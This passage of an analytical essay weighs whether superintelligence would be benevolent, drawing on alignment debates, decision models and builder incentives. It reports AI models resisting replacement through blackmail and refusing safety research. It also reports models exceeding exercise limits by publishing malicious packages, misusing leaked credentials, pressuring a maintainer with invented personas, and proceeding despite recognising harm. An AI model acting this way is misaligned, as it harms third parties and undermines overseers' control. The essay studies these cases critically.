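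Leitl also expected builders to start with evolution, because he thought no one would program a superintelligence explicitly and evolutionary algorithms were by far the simplest way to get robust intelligence. He was right about explicit programming, but engineers now train the most capable systems mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to reduce a measure of error, rather than by making programs compete to survive. That weakens the case for expecting a superintelligence to inherit a will to live.

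### The step that failed

Yudkowsky gave up the belief in automatic benevolence in stages. In the thread he said that programmers would have to build friendliness in, yet the following spring he still thought a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical. By the end of 2004 he was calling the belief a mistake. In *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a message to the SL4 list, Yudkowsky (2004) traced it to his childhood, when his parents and others repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality, benevolence or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, grew used to arguing against it, and so became prone to making the opposite mistake about machines.

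His argument had the following steps:

1. If anything is objectively right, a sufficiently intelligent mind can find out what it is.
2. A mind that knows what is right will do it.
3. A superintelligence will therefore do what is right, whatever goals it starts with.

Greater intelligence need not make a mind benevolent. It helps the mind find things out, but what the mind does with that knowledge depends on how it ranks outcomes. An atheist scholar can know what a religion forbids, and predict what its priests will say about a new case, without feeling any pull to obey. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motive to do it. If they are correct, the scholar is only describing a religious judgment, and a machine could likewise describe human morality perfectly without making a moral judgment.

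The calculation that had led Yudkowsky to favour building a superintelligence has the same gap. He concluded that he should act as though objective morality existed, because his choices would make no difference if it didn't. That reasoning assumes someone who already wants to do what is objectively right. A machine would reason this way only if someone built it to score its actions as he did.

His observation about people may still be correct. Humans share a brain design and have roughly the same capacity for sympathy and shame, so a more intelligent human may well be better at seeing what those feelings call for. But even if a study found a strong link between intelligence and kindness in humans, the link might not hold for a mind without that capacity.

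Yudkowsky did not immediately change how he worked after accepting that benevolence has to be designed. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that for six years he "hadn't been updating", and that he finally had to admit he did not know how to build a superintelligence safely. A reader's comment dates this admission to late 2002. He had understood that even if you did everything you were supposed to do, "Nature was still allowed to kill you". Effort and good intentions would not protect builders from a machine with the wrong goal.

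Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness and AI design were one problem, since "Do the right thing" was the AI itself, not a module. Builders could not add a conscience to a finished machine, because its goals would already determine what all its other abilities worked towards. In the 2004 message he admitted to missing the days when he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem", but he had concluded that he could use only algorithms whose workings he understood, a standard that the companies building today's models don't meet.

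### Two ideas that took its place

The first idea is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, which Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to a high score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program uses the same skill to lose as quickly as it can. Leitl made this point in the thread when Molloy said that AIs would be friendly because that was the intelligent way to behave. Leitl replied that humans are intelligent and cause more agony than any other animal, because intelligence lets them pursue their aims on a larger scale, and that cats or weasels with the same powers would have done worse.

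Some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, since a very simple mind cannot have a goal it cannot represent. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds can exist, so it refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be good but doesn't show that a bad one is likely.

The second idea is that the same means are useful for very different goals. Yudkowsky had relied on it to defend his own design. In a passage that Leitl quotes, he argued that an AI needs curiosity to learn, and that learning makes it better at manipulating reality and so more efficiently friendly. Leitl replied that it also means "the exact opposite", because a devil needs power too. A hostile AI would therefore want to learn, just as a friendly one would.

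Omohundro (2008) generalized the argument. He defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or something else, an AI that can look ahead will choose the actions most likely to meet its goals, and one of those actions is to improve itself. Suppose an AI places a value V on reaching its goal, and a step raises its chance of success by d but sacrifices something it values at c. The AI takes the step whenever d × V is greater than c. Getting more computers, or preventing anyone from switching it off, raises the chance of reaching most goals, so an AI with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of curing cancer will both consider these steps.

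The formula also covers the exceptions. If the goal is modest and nearly complete, d is close to zero and extra power is useless. If the AI counts harm to people as a large cost, c is high and the AI leaves them alone. An AI that wants its operators to be able to switch it off has no reason to resist them. The danger therefore depends on whether the builders can get such limits into the machine. The claim that "most goals" are dangerous is of little use to them, since they would not be picking a goal at random.

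Together the two ideas mean that a disaster could happen without malice. On Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan discussed Yudkowsky's short statement of both ideas and quickly accepted one of them. A commenter called John pointed out that dangerous AIs would then be easy to make by accident, so producing one wouldn't require a malevolent government. Another commenter asked why Caplan gave so little weight to very rapid gains in capability, which would leave people no time to correct such an accident.

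### Replies from Goertzel and Hibbard

Ben Goertzel complained in 2010 that people who warn about AI confuse what is possible with what is likely. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) added that they mistake a danger of one kind of AI for a danger of all kinds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture an intelligent system as maximising a reward, and then worry that someone will reward it for something foolish, such as covering the universe with paperclips. Goertzel preferred the picture of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which intelligence organises and develops itself while closely tied to a changing environment that it only partly understands, and would have no fixed goal to pursue to the end.

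He accepted much of the rest. He expected the gap between human-level AI and a world-transforming Singularity to be well under 16 years, and thought a superintelligence would be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse. His distinction is a good one, because Omohundro's argument covers only systems that pursue goals, so it does not apply to a mind without stable goals. But such a mind could still be dangerous. If its aims change as it grows, nobody can say whether they will still take people into account, and Leitl feared this open-ended development.

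A recent essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from how developers build AI. Animals want to survive because natural selection removed the ones that didn't. Developers select AI systems for how well they perform tasks, so the systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role, and need no aims of their own. The essay accepts that intelligence and goals are independent, and argues from this that a very intelligent system might want nothing at all. This is a fair use of the idea, but once someone gives a system a difficult task and many hours to complete it, the task serves as a goal, and the formula above applies for as long as the task lasts.

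Bill Hibbard accepted that an AI would maximise a reward but argued that it could learn the right one. He and Yudkowsky had quarrelled in 2003 about an AI that sought human happiness. They resumed the argument in June 2006, when Yudkowsky wanted to use the idea in a book chapter as an example of failure. Yudkowsky expected the machine to fill the world with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, called this inconsistent because it described a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being.

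Yudkowsky replied that the machine would be able to distinguish the two, but might not classify them as its makers wished. He imagined an AI that learns from three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, marked as bad. It is then given eighteen new things to classify, including two human smiles, three smiley faces and some galaxies. It could mark only the human smiles as good, or the smiley faces too, and either answer would fit the first fifteen examples. Those examples are logically consistent with all 2^18, or 262,144, ways of sorting the new things, so the learner's own tendencies decide among them. He compared this to a well-known and possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned to recognise cloudy days.

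Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about what a human being is, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify things as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". Yudkowsky expected that reward to fail too, because the mind would satisfy it with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of people who agreed.

Later systems have partly supported both. Language models learn from human writing how people use words, and no one has to explain to them that a smiley face is not a person, so Hibbard was closer to the truth about recognition. But with his "if" he conceded the other half of the argument, because the agreement then comes from what the trainers reward and not from intelligence alone. He thought no one could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and that "more likely" was the most anyone could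 claim.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fullest popular statement of the opposite view. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *IABIED Book Review* identifies three beliefs behind their confidence that builders would fail to give it good goals. They believe that human values are a tiny target among all possible goals, that current training aims at this target badly, and that the problem shares the features that make space probes and nuclear reactors hard to get right.

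The authors illustrate how small a target human values are by imagining birds that care deeply about having a prime number of stones in their nests. Human morality would look as arbitrary to the birds as their concern with primes looks to us. The authors' confidence that a superintelligence would miss the target is like being nearly sure that a given lottery ticket will lose without knowing which number will win.

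The comparison assumes that builders pick a goal more or less at random. Suppose only one possible goal in a billion would let people survive, but training favours such goals over the others by a factor of k. The odds of a survivable goal are then about k to a billion. If k is ten billion, the chance of survival is 91%, and if k is a hundred million, it is 9%. However rare survivable goals are, the chance of survival also depends on how strongly training favours them, which the argument from rarity does not address.

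Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate argument about whether engineers can give an AI the goals they intend. A modern AI develops its goals as engineers reward good results, rather than having them written in directly, and several different goals can produce the same results in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Humans came to want tasty food and sex instead, and now use artificial sweeteners and contraceptives.

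*IABIED Book Review* describes an experiment that the book apparently leaves out. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in training, and the AI had learned to get to the end.

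In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the comparison between AI training and evolution. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and report that its critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that gradient descent is more like learning than like evolution, because it adjusts every connection in the network directly, while natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They conclude, "You do get what you train for." On this view, a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing and then rewarded for being helpful should turn out fairly decent.

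They are right that evolution is a poor model of training, but CoinRun shows that their conclusion does not follow. Gradient descent directly controlled that network too, and it still produced the wrong goal because the training examples did not distinguish it from the right one. More varied examples would have helped, and human writing is extremely varied. But no set of examples shows what an AI would do if it could overpower everyone and get away with it. The case of lending is also only partly reassuring. Medieval Christians grew up hearing that usury was a sin, yet their bankers found ways around the ban once lending became profitable enough.

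Barnett and colleagues also examine the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien drives, such as blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and antisemitism. They point out that humans do all of these things. As a reader commented under the essay, this is a strong objection to the word "alien" but a weaker one to the fear of superintelligence. A human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster, just because their preferences differed from other people's.

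Their most serious charge is that no observation could count against the book's theory. If models behave badly, the theory predicted it, and if they behave well, they are only pretending. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The charge is partly fair, because a theory that fits both outcomes gets no support from either. But people trust the colleague because they have known many other colleagues, whereas no one has experience with superintelligences.

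The two sides also disagree about whether people will get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares think every safeguard must be in place before an AI becomes strong enough to take over the world, because a failure after that is final. Barnett and colleagues think there is a wide range of capability in which an AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to switch off but unable to take over the world. AIs in that range would make mistakes that people could observe and correct, as people have done with successive language models. This depends on how quickly AIs pass through that range and whether their faults show while they are in it.

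### How current models have behaved

Both sides draw on a 2025 test of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave the model access to e-mails that hinted it might soon be replaced and contained private information about the engineer responsible. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model threatened to reveal the information in 84% of runs, even when it was told that the new model would have similar values. This resembles the drive for survival that Omohundro's argument predicts, but it fits the argument badly, because an AI that cared only about its goals should not resist a successor that shares them. The model may have valued its own survival, or it may have been imitating the many humans and fictional computers that do.

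In another test, the same model found evidence of falsified data at a fictional drug company and, with only vague instructions, reported it to regulators and a newsroom. This could be evidence that training on human writing gives an AI a conscience. But its makers had not asked it to act on its conscience, and an AI that does is safe only if its judgment is good.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when given the chance as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, confirmed no case of sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. The finding is evidence against the claim that today's methods always produce secretly hostile machines. It does not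 show whether a stronger model with better opportunities would also abstain, and the institute describes such tests as still nascent in *Investigating models for misalignment*.

More troubling evidence came from four accidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional company and told that it had no internet access, but someone had left the access on by mistake.

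In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It needed an e-mail address to open an account and a phone number to get the address, so it tried to use payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number. It eventually found a free e-mail provider and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security firms that check new software, and the model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter a live database. This illustrates the second idea on a small scale, because the model sought money only to buy a phone number that would help it finish an exercise.

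Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested how much that mattered by changing the model's input at chosen points in the record and rerunning it from there.

| What the researchers did | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model | Judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems; in the original run it clearly said so at about 1% of steps |
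| Added signs that the target was real, just before it committed to the upload | Said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise just as often, in about 45% |
| Added a line saying flatly that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
| Reminded it, immediately before its next step, to stay within the task | Stopped in 90% of runs |
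| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

The model could therefore recognise the real internet, and it had some limit on harming real people, since the flat statement stopped the upload. But the limit was weak: the model disregarded it when ambiguous evidence favoured carrying on, and a reminder lost its effect within three turns as the model kept going. This behaviour fits neither the alien purpose that Yudkowsky and Soares predict nor the decency that Barnett and colleagues expect. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between models, and no aim beyond the exercise.

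These results are limited because the altered records still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. The researchers also used other AI models to classify most of the answers, and they ran the model without the safeguards that protect ordinary users.

Such conduct can be rare on average but common in the circumstances that matter. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of cyber exercises in which a model might have reached the internet, and it found six runs like these, or one in 23,500. In a test that imitated the worst situation, Mythos 5 did severe harm about 80% of the time. Even a low rate makes failure likely over enough occasions. If the chance of failure is one in 23,500 on each of 23,500 independent occasions, the chance of no failures at all is 37%. People can tolerate that as long as each failure is as small as these were.

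UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to learn what they could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI reported that some of the agents under test had kept up potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. After failing to get some protected data out of a simulated network, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on the software site GitHub and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

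AISI's researchers replayed the test and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. It attacked just as often, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, adds that when the researchers asked the model whether going ahead would cause harm, it often said yes and went ahead anyway. In the PyPI case, a plain statement had stopped the upload. The two scenarios differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the replay shows that telling the model its victim is real doesn't always stop it.

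The replays are good evidence of the flaw in Yudkowsky's early argument, because the model could state that an act was harmful and do it anyway. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The researchers started the replays from points in a record where the model was already pursuing a task by any means, and a later system with different training might have firmer limits or none.

Comparisons between models bear more directly on whether intelligence brings benevolence. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the GitHub record from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. One of the four incidents from September involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer, but it stopped as soon as it discovered its mistake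 and later admitted that its reasoning had been biased. Its stopping may have been luck, since it carried on in most replays. Still, two models of similar ability behaved quite differently. The older Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and attacked because it assumed it had permission. It attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that it had none.

Training seems to explain more of this than ability does. In Anthropic's imitation of the PyPI case, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did severe harm about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced the biased reasoning, though it could not identify the source of that reasoning. This gives some support to people who expect to correct AIs as they go along. But the newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings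 were simulated, which was true, so the test could not show what they would do to a real victim.

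## Whether the builders' judgment is biased

If a superintelligence is only as benevolent as its builders make it, they need to be able to tell whether they have succeeded, and Leitl and Hibbard did not trust them to. Builders might wrongly abandon a machine that would have been safe, but there are three reasons to expect most of their errors to favour building. The group with the most favourable view of the project acts first, builders may receive a larger share of the gains than of the losses, and people who start ambitious ventures tend to overrate their chances. Critics often combine these reasons into one accusation of greed or vanity, but the first would apply even if every builder were selfless and modest.

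### The most optimistic group decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows. None of the scientists is selfish, but the most optimistic one's judgment decides the outcome for the whole group.

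In the general case, let V be the true value to the world of building something, which nobody knows, and suppose that each of N groups estimates V with an independent random error. A group builds if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, a group builds only if its error is larger than −V. If F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d, each group builds by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V). All N groups hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one builds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

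Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group then has a 16% chance of building. With five groups, the chance that all hold back is 0.841^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one builds is 58%. The groups' estimates are right on average, but whether anyone builds depends on the highest one. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder has usually overestimated what the prize was worth.

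The groups can reduce the danger in several ways, some of which don't even require them to talk to one another. For the same five groups and the same bad project, the chances are:

| How the five groups decide | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% |
| One group, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% |
| Each builds only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% |
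| They hold a majority vote | 3% |
| They pool their estimates and act on the average | 1% |

A higher bar still lets most good projects go ahead. If V were +1, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the five would clear a bar of 1. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that people can defer to a group's decision without giving up their own opinion.

These calculations assume that the groups make independent errors. AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If they shared all of them, five companies would all make the same decision, and the chance of a bad launch would fall from 58% to 16%. But pooling and voting would then not help, because every company would be making the same error.

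The paper also points out that a vote among those able to build a project leaves out most people who think it is bad, because they don't usually acquire the means to carry it out. This weakness is serious for AI. If twenty teams consider the project above and only the five most optimistic raise the money and hire the staff, a majority of those five will approve whenever at least three of the original twenty had estimates above zero, which happens 64% of the time. Five teams picked at random would have approved it 3% of the time. Similar selection can happen inside a company when worried employees leave, as the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. Agreement among the leading AI companies would therefore be weaker evidence that building is wise than it might look.

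There is historical evidence on both sides. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. But Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong, and many people are glad he did. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had always deferred to the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their principle. The objection is fair against a general rule, but people survived the unilateral acts in that record, including the bad ones, so the record is much weaker evidence about an act that might leave no survivors.

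The model also assumes that the project is worth the same whoever undertakes it. Builders who consider themselves more careful than their rivals deny this. They may agree that superintelligence is a bad idea and still prefer to build it themselves. Joseph Rotblat reasoned similarly. In 1939 he saw that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he started Britain's own project by confiding in colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing he had overestimated the German threat.

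### What a builder stands to gain

Suppose a builder gains B if the machine works and loses C if it causes a disaster, and let p now be the probability of disaster. The builder expects to come out ahead when (1 − p)B is greater than pC, or when p is below B/(B + C). This is the same formula used earlier for society's limit, but a builder counts different gains and losses.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing, they might die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do, which would give them about 1,400 years. Success would add 1,360 years and disaster would take away 40, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below 1,360/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

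A launch within the 97% limit would lengthen the average life, but that doesn't settle whether people should accept it. The limit also depends heavily on how much they value distant centuries. If each year counts for 3% less than the year before, the limit falls to about 44%. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, so most people give the later years less weight than they have in this simple sum.

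Everyone alive could share in the longer life, so the hope of it does not by itself give builders different interests from the public. Their interests differ because some wealth goes only to the builders and some losses fall on people the builders leave out. The figures below are in years of good life, and all are invented except those for the 1,400-year lifespan.

| Who decides, and what they count | Gain | Loss | Accepts a risk below |
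|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with 40 years left who expects modest benefits | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| The same person, if success also brings wealth worth 10 years | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Someone who expects to live 1,400 years | 1,360 | 40 | 97% |
| A society that expects modest benefits and adds 960 years per person for future generations | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The same society, if it also expects 1,400-year lives | 1,360 | 1,000 | 58% |

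Wealth changes the limit less than either of the other two considerations. A builder who hopes to live for centuries may therefore be more dangerous than one who wants to be rich, and may sincerely believe they are serving the public. In an earlier paper, from 2003, Bostrom did count future generations, and found that even a very long delay could be right if it made extinction less likely.

Money is special because it can arrive before anyone knows how the project turned out. If builders can enjoy wealth worth w in advance, the limit becomes (B + w)/(B + C). In the table's second row, receiving the same ten years' worth beforehand raises the limit from 33% to 40%. Such early wealth is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth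 period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' interests with the public good, and an independent trust can elect most of its board. Those are real checks, but nobody has yet seen how they work when a pause would cost a listed company of that size a great deal of money.

Even on assumptions that favour haste, Bostrom often recommends a pause. In his fuller models, safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so it is best to build the system quickly and then wait, typically for months or a few years, before using it. He warns, however, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A builder with a rival close behind may be unable to wait, so competition can lead it to accept more risk than even a selfish builder without rivals would choose. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who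 at 58 is in an age group that Bostrom expects to favour an early launch, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances.

There is less direct evidence that these incentives have changed anyone's judgment. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote in his resignation letter that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter, which armageddonprose reprinted in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, gave no example, so readers cannot tell whether those pressures led to a bad decision about safety.

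### Overconfidence and the forecasting record

Overconfidence is a mistake about the size of the risk. A builder who would accept any risk below 20% will go ahead if they think the risk is 5% when it is really 40%. They can make this mistake even if they want only what other people want.

People who start businesses are a well-studied example. In 1988 the management researchers Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, but only 39% gave a business like theirs those odds. A third said they were certain to succeed. Some of the optimism is selection, because people who thought poorly of their prospects never opened a business. But selection doesn't easily explain why the owners rated their own chances so far above those of similar businesses.

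Nobody has run the same test on the people building superintelligence. If they share such a bias, it makes the unilateralist's curse much worse. In the earlier example of five groups and a project worth −1, if a shared bias raises every group's estimate by one standard error, each group has a 50% chance of building, and the chance that at least one builds rises from 58% to 97%.

Surveys of risk estimates do not show that AI specialists are simply complacent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record of forecasting world events, put it at 0.38%. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human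 control. Specialists also expect more good from AI than other people do. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of its AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

These results count against the idea that closeness to the technology blinds people to its dangers. But most of the people surveyed do not run AI companies or decide when to launch a model, and some of the tournament's experts had chosen to study AI risk, probably because it already worried them. Nobody yet knows whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate.

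Forecasts about capability are easier to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected too much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. That is "slightly too optimistic" compared with everyone else's errors, but at the upper end it is three times as long as they predicted.

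Some of the other misses were very large. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

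Todd had published a case for human-level AI by 2030, so the conclusion that people expected too little fits his earlier position, though he also counts his own forecasts among the failures. A year and a half is a short period, and the questions were not independent, since one burst of progress could exceed many forecasts at once. Company leaders also had an advantage unrelated to good judgment. They see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they are partly forecasting their own plans.

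Their record rebuts the common complaint that builders habitually exaggerate how fast AI will improve, but it gives little support to their judgment about whether a superintelligence would be benevolent. Somebody who forecasts a benchmark score finds out within months whether they were right, and can improve. Todd noticed two errors in his own method, corrected them by the end of 2025, and made better forecasts afterwards. People who predict the goals of a superintelligence have never had a result to learn from, and the first may come too late to help them. Developers can also give a model the capabilities they want without getting the behavior they want. Anthropic set out to make Claude Mythos 5 capable and succeeded, but nobody there meant it to publish a malicious package during an exercise.

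If the builders are right about how quickly AI will advance, a mistaken belief that it will be benevolent is more dangerous, because the powerful system will arrive when they predicted and leave less time to notice the mistake. Their record of being right about speed also makes it harder to dismiss company leaders when they say that the risk will come soon.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed, though he disagrees with the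 campaigners for a slowdown on almost everything else.

The statement says that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement yet races to achieve it first. The fuller version, reported in ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026), adds that the company uses an image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that benefit only itself.

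Anthropic's own words largely support the first charge. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a release from a campaign group whose founders signed the statement, sets them side by side. In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to control AI and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Yet Anthropic has said it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company described in its stock market filing a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a potential competitive advantage. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress,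 because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The phrase "races to build it first" is partly an interpretation. The documents show that Anthropic pursues self-improvement and sees commercial value in it, but not that it goes as fast as it can. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called Anthropic the guiltiest of all the AI companies, but the release does not compare it with the others. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026. The release also opens by saying that experts agree this pursuit will rapidly create systems nobody can control. The surveys above show that experts do not agree on this, so the critics are presenting a conjecture as a fact.

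The record on weakened commitments is clearer. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic's 2023 policy barred it from training or releasing models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. The company might therefore have had to stop while its competitors carried on. The version adopted in February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic now promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", a passage quoted by Axios and reprinted by armageddonprose. Unlike the old promise, which applied however close rivals were, the new one can lapse just when competition is fiercest. The word "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the new policy and the press covered it at once. The release also accuses the company of removing key tripwires for self-improvement, but at least one survives,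 since the November filing relied on it.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic's policies were weaker to begin with than the statement implies. In her view, they always concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected ordinary harms, such as errors and fraud, and the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

The lobbying charge is the hardest to judge. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic would not back a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators had removed key provisions. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress, and thezvi, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Anthropic did, however, endorse a California law in 2025 that requires large developers, including itself, to publish their safety plans. The company has evidently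 sought milder rules than its critics want. But a rule that benefits "only" Anthropic would have to burden its rivals more than itself, and a weak law that applies to every large developer doesn't obviously do that.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but Amodei gave the company's position the next day, at the opening of trading. He said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". In an interview he compared AI's help with research to a car that can suddenly do 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic would drive at perhaps 90 and use the rest of the gain to build the model properly. The Los Angeles Times also reports that he called the pull between safety and progress one of the central tensions at the company.

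Amodei's promise has no exception for a company that has lost its lead, but the written policy does. If a rival caught up, investors and the public would learn which of the two Anthropic meant. The comparison to 90 miles an hour is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the company's progress has roughly doubled. Both can be right only if progress would have more than tripled without restraint, as the comparison implies, and nobody outside the company can check that.

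The documents show that Anthropic relaxed its promises in the direction its incentives favored, but not that it misjudges the danger. It could have estimated the risk correctly and concluded that stopping alone would only let somebody worse take the lead.

### The charge that warnings are self-serving

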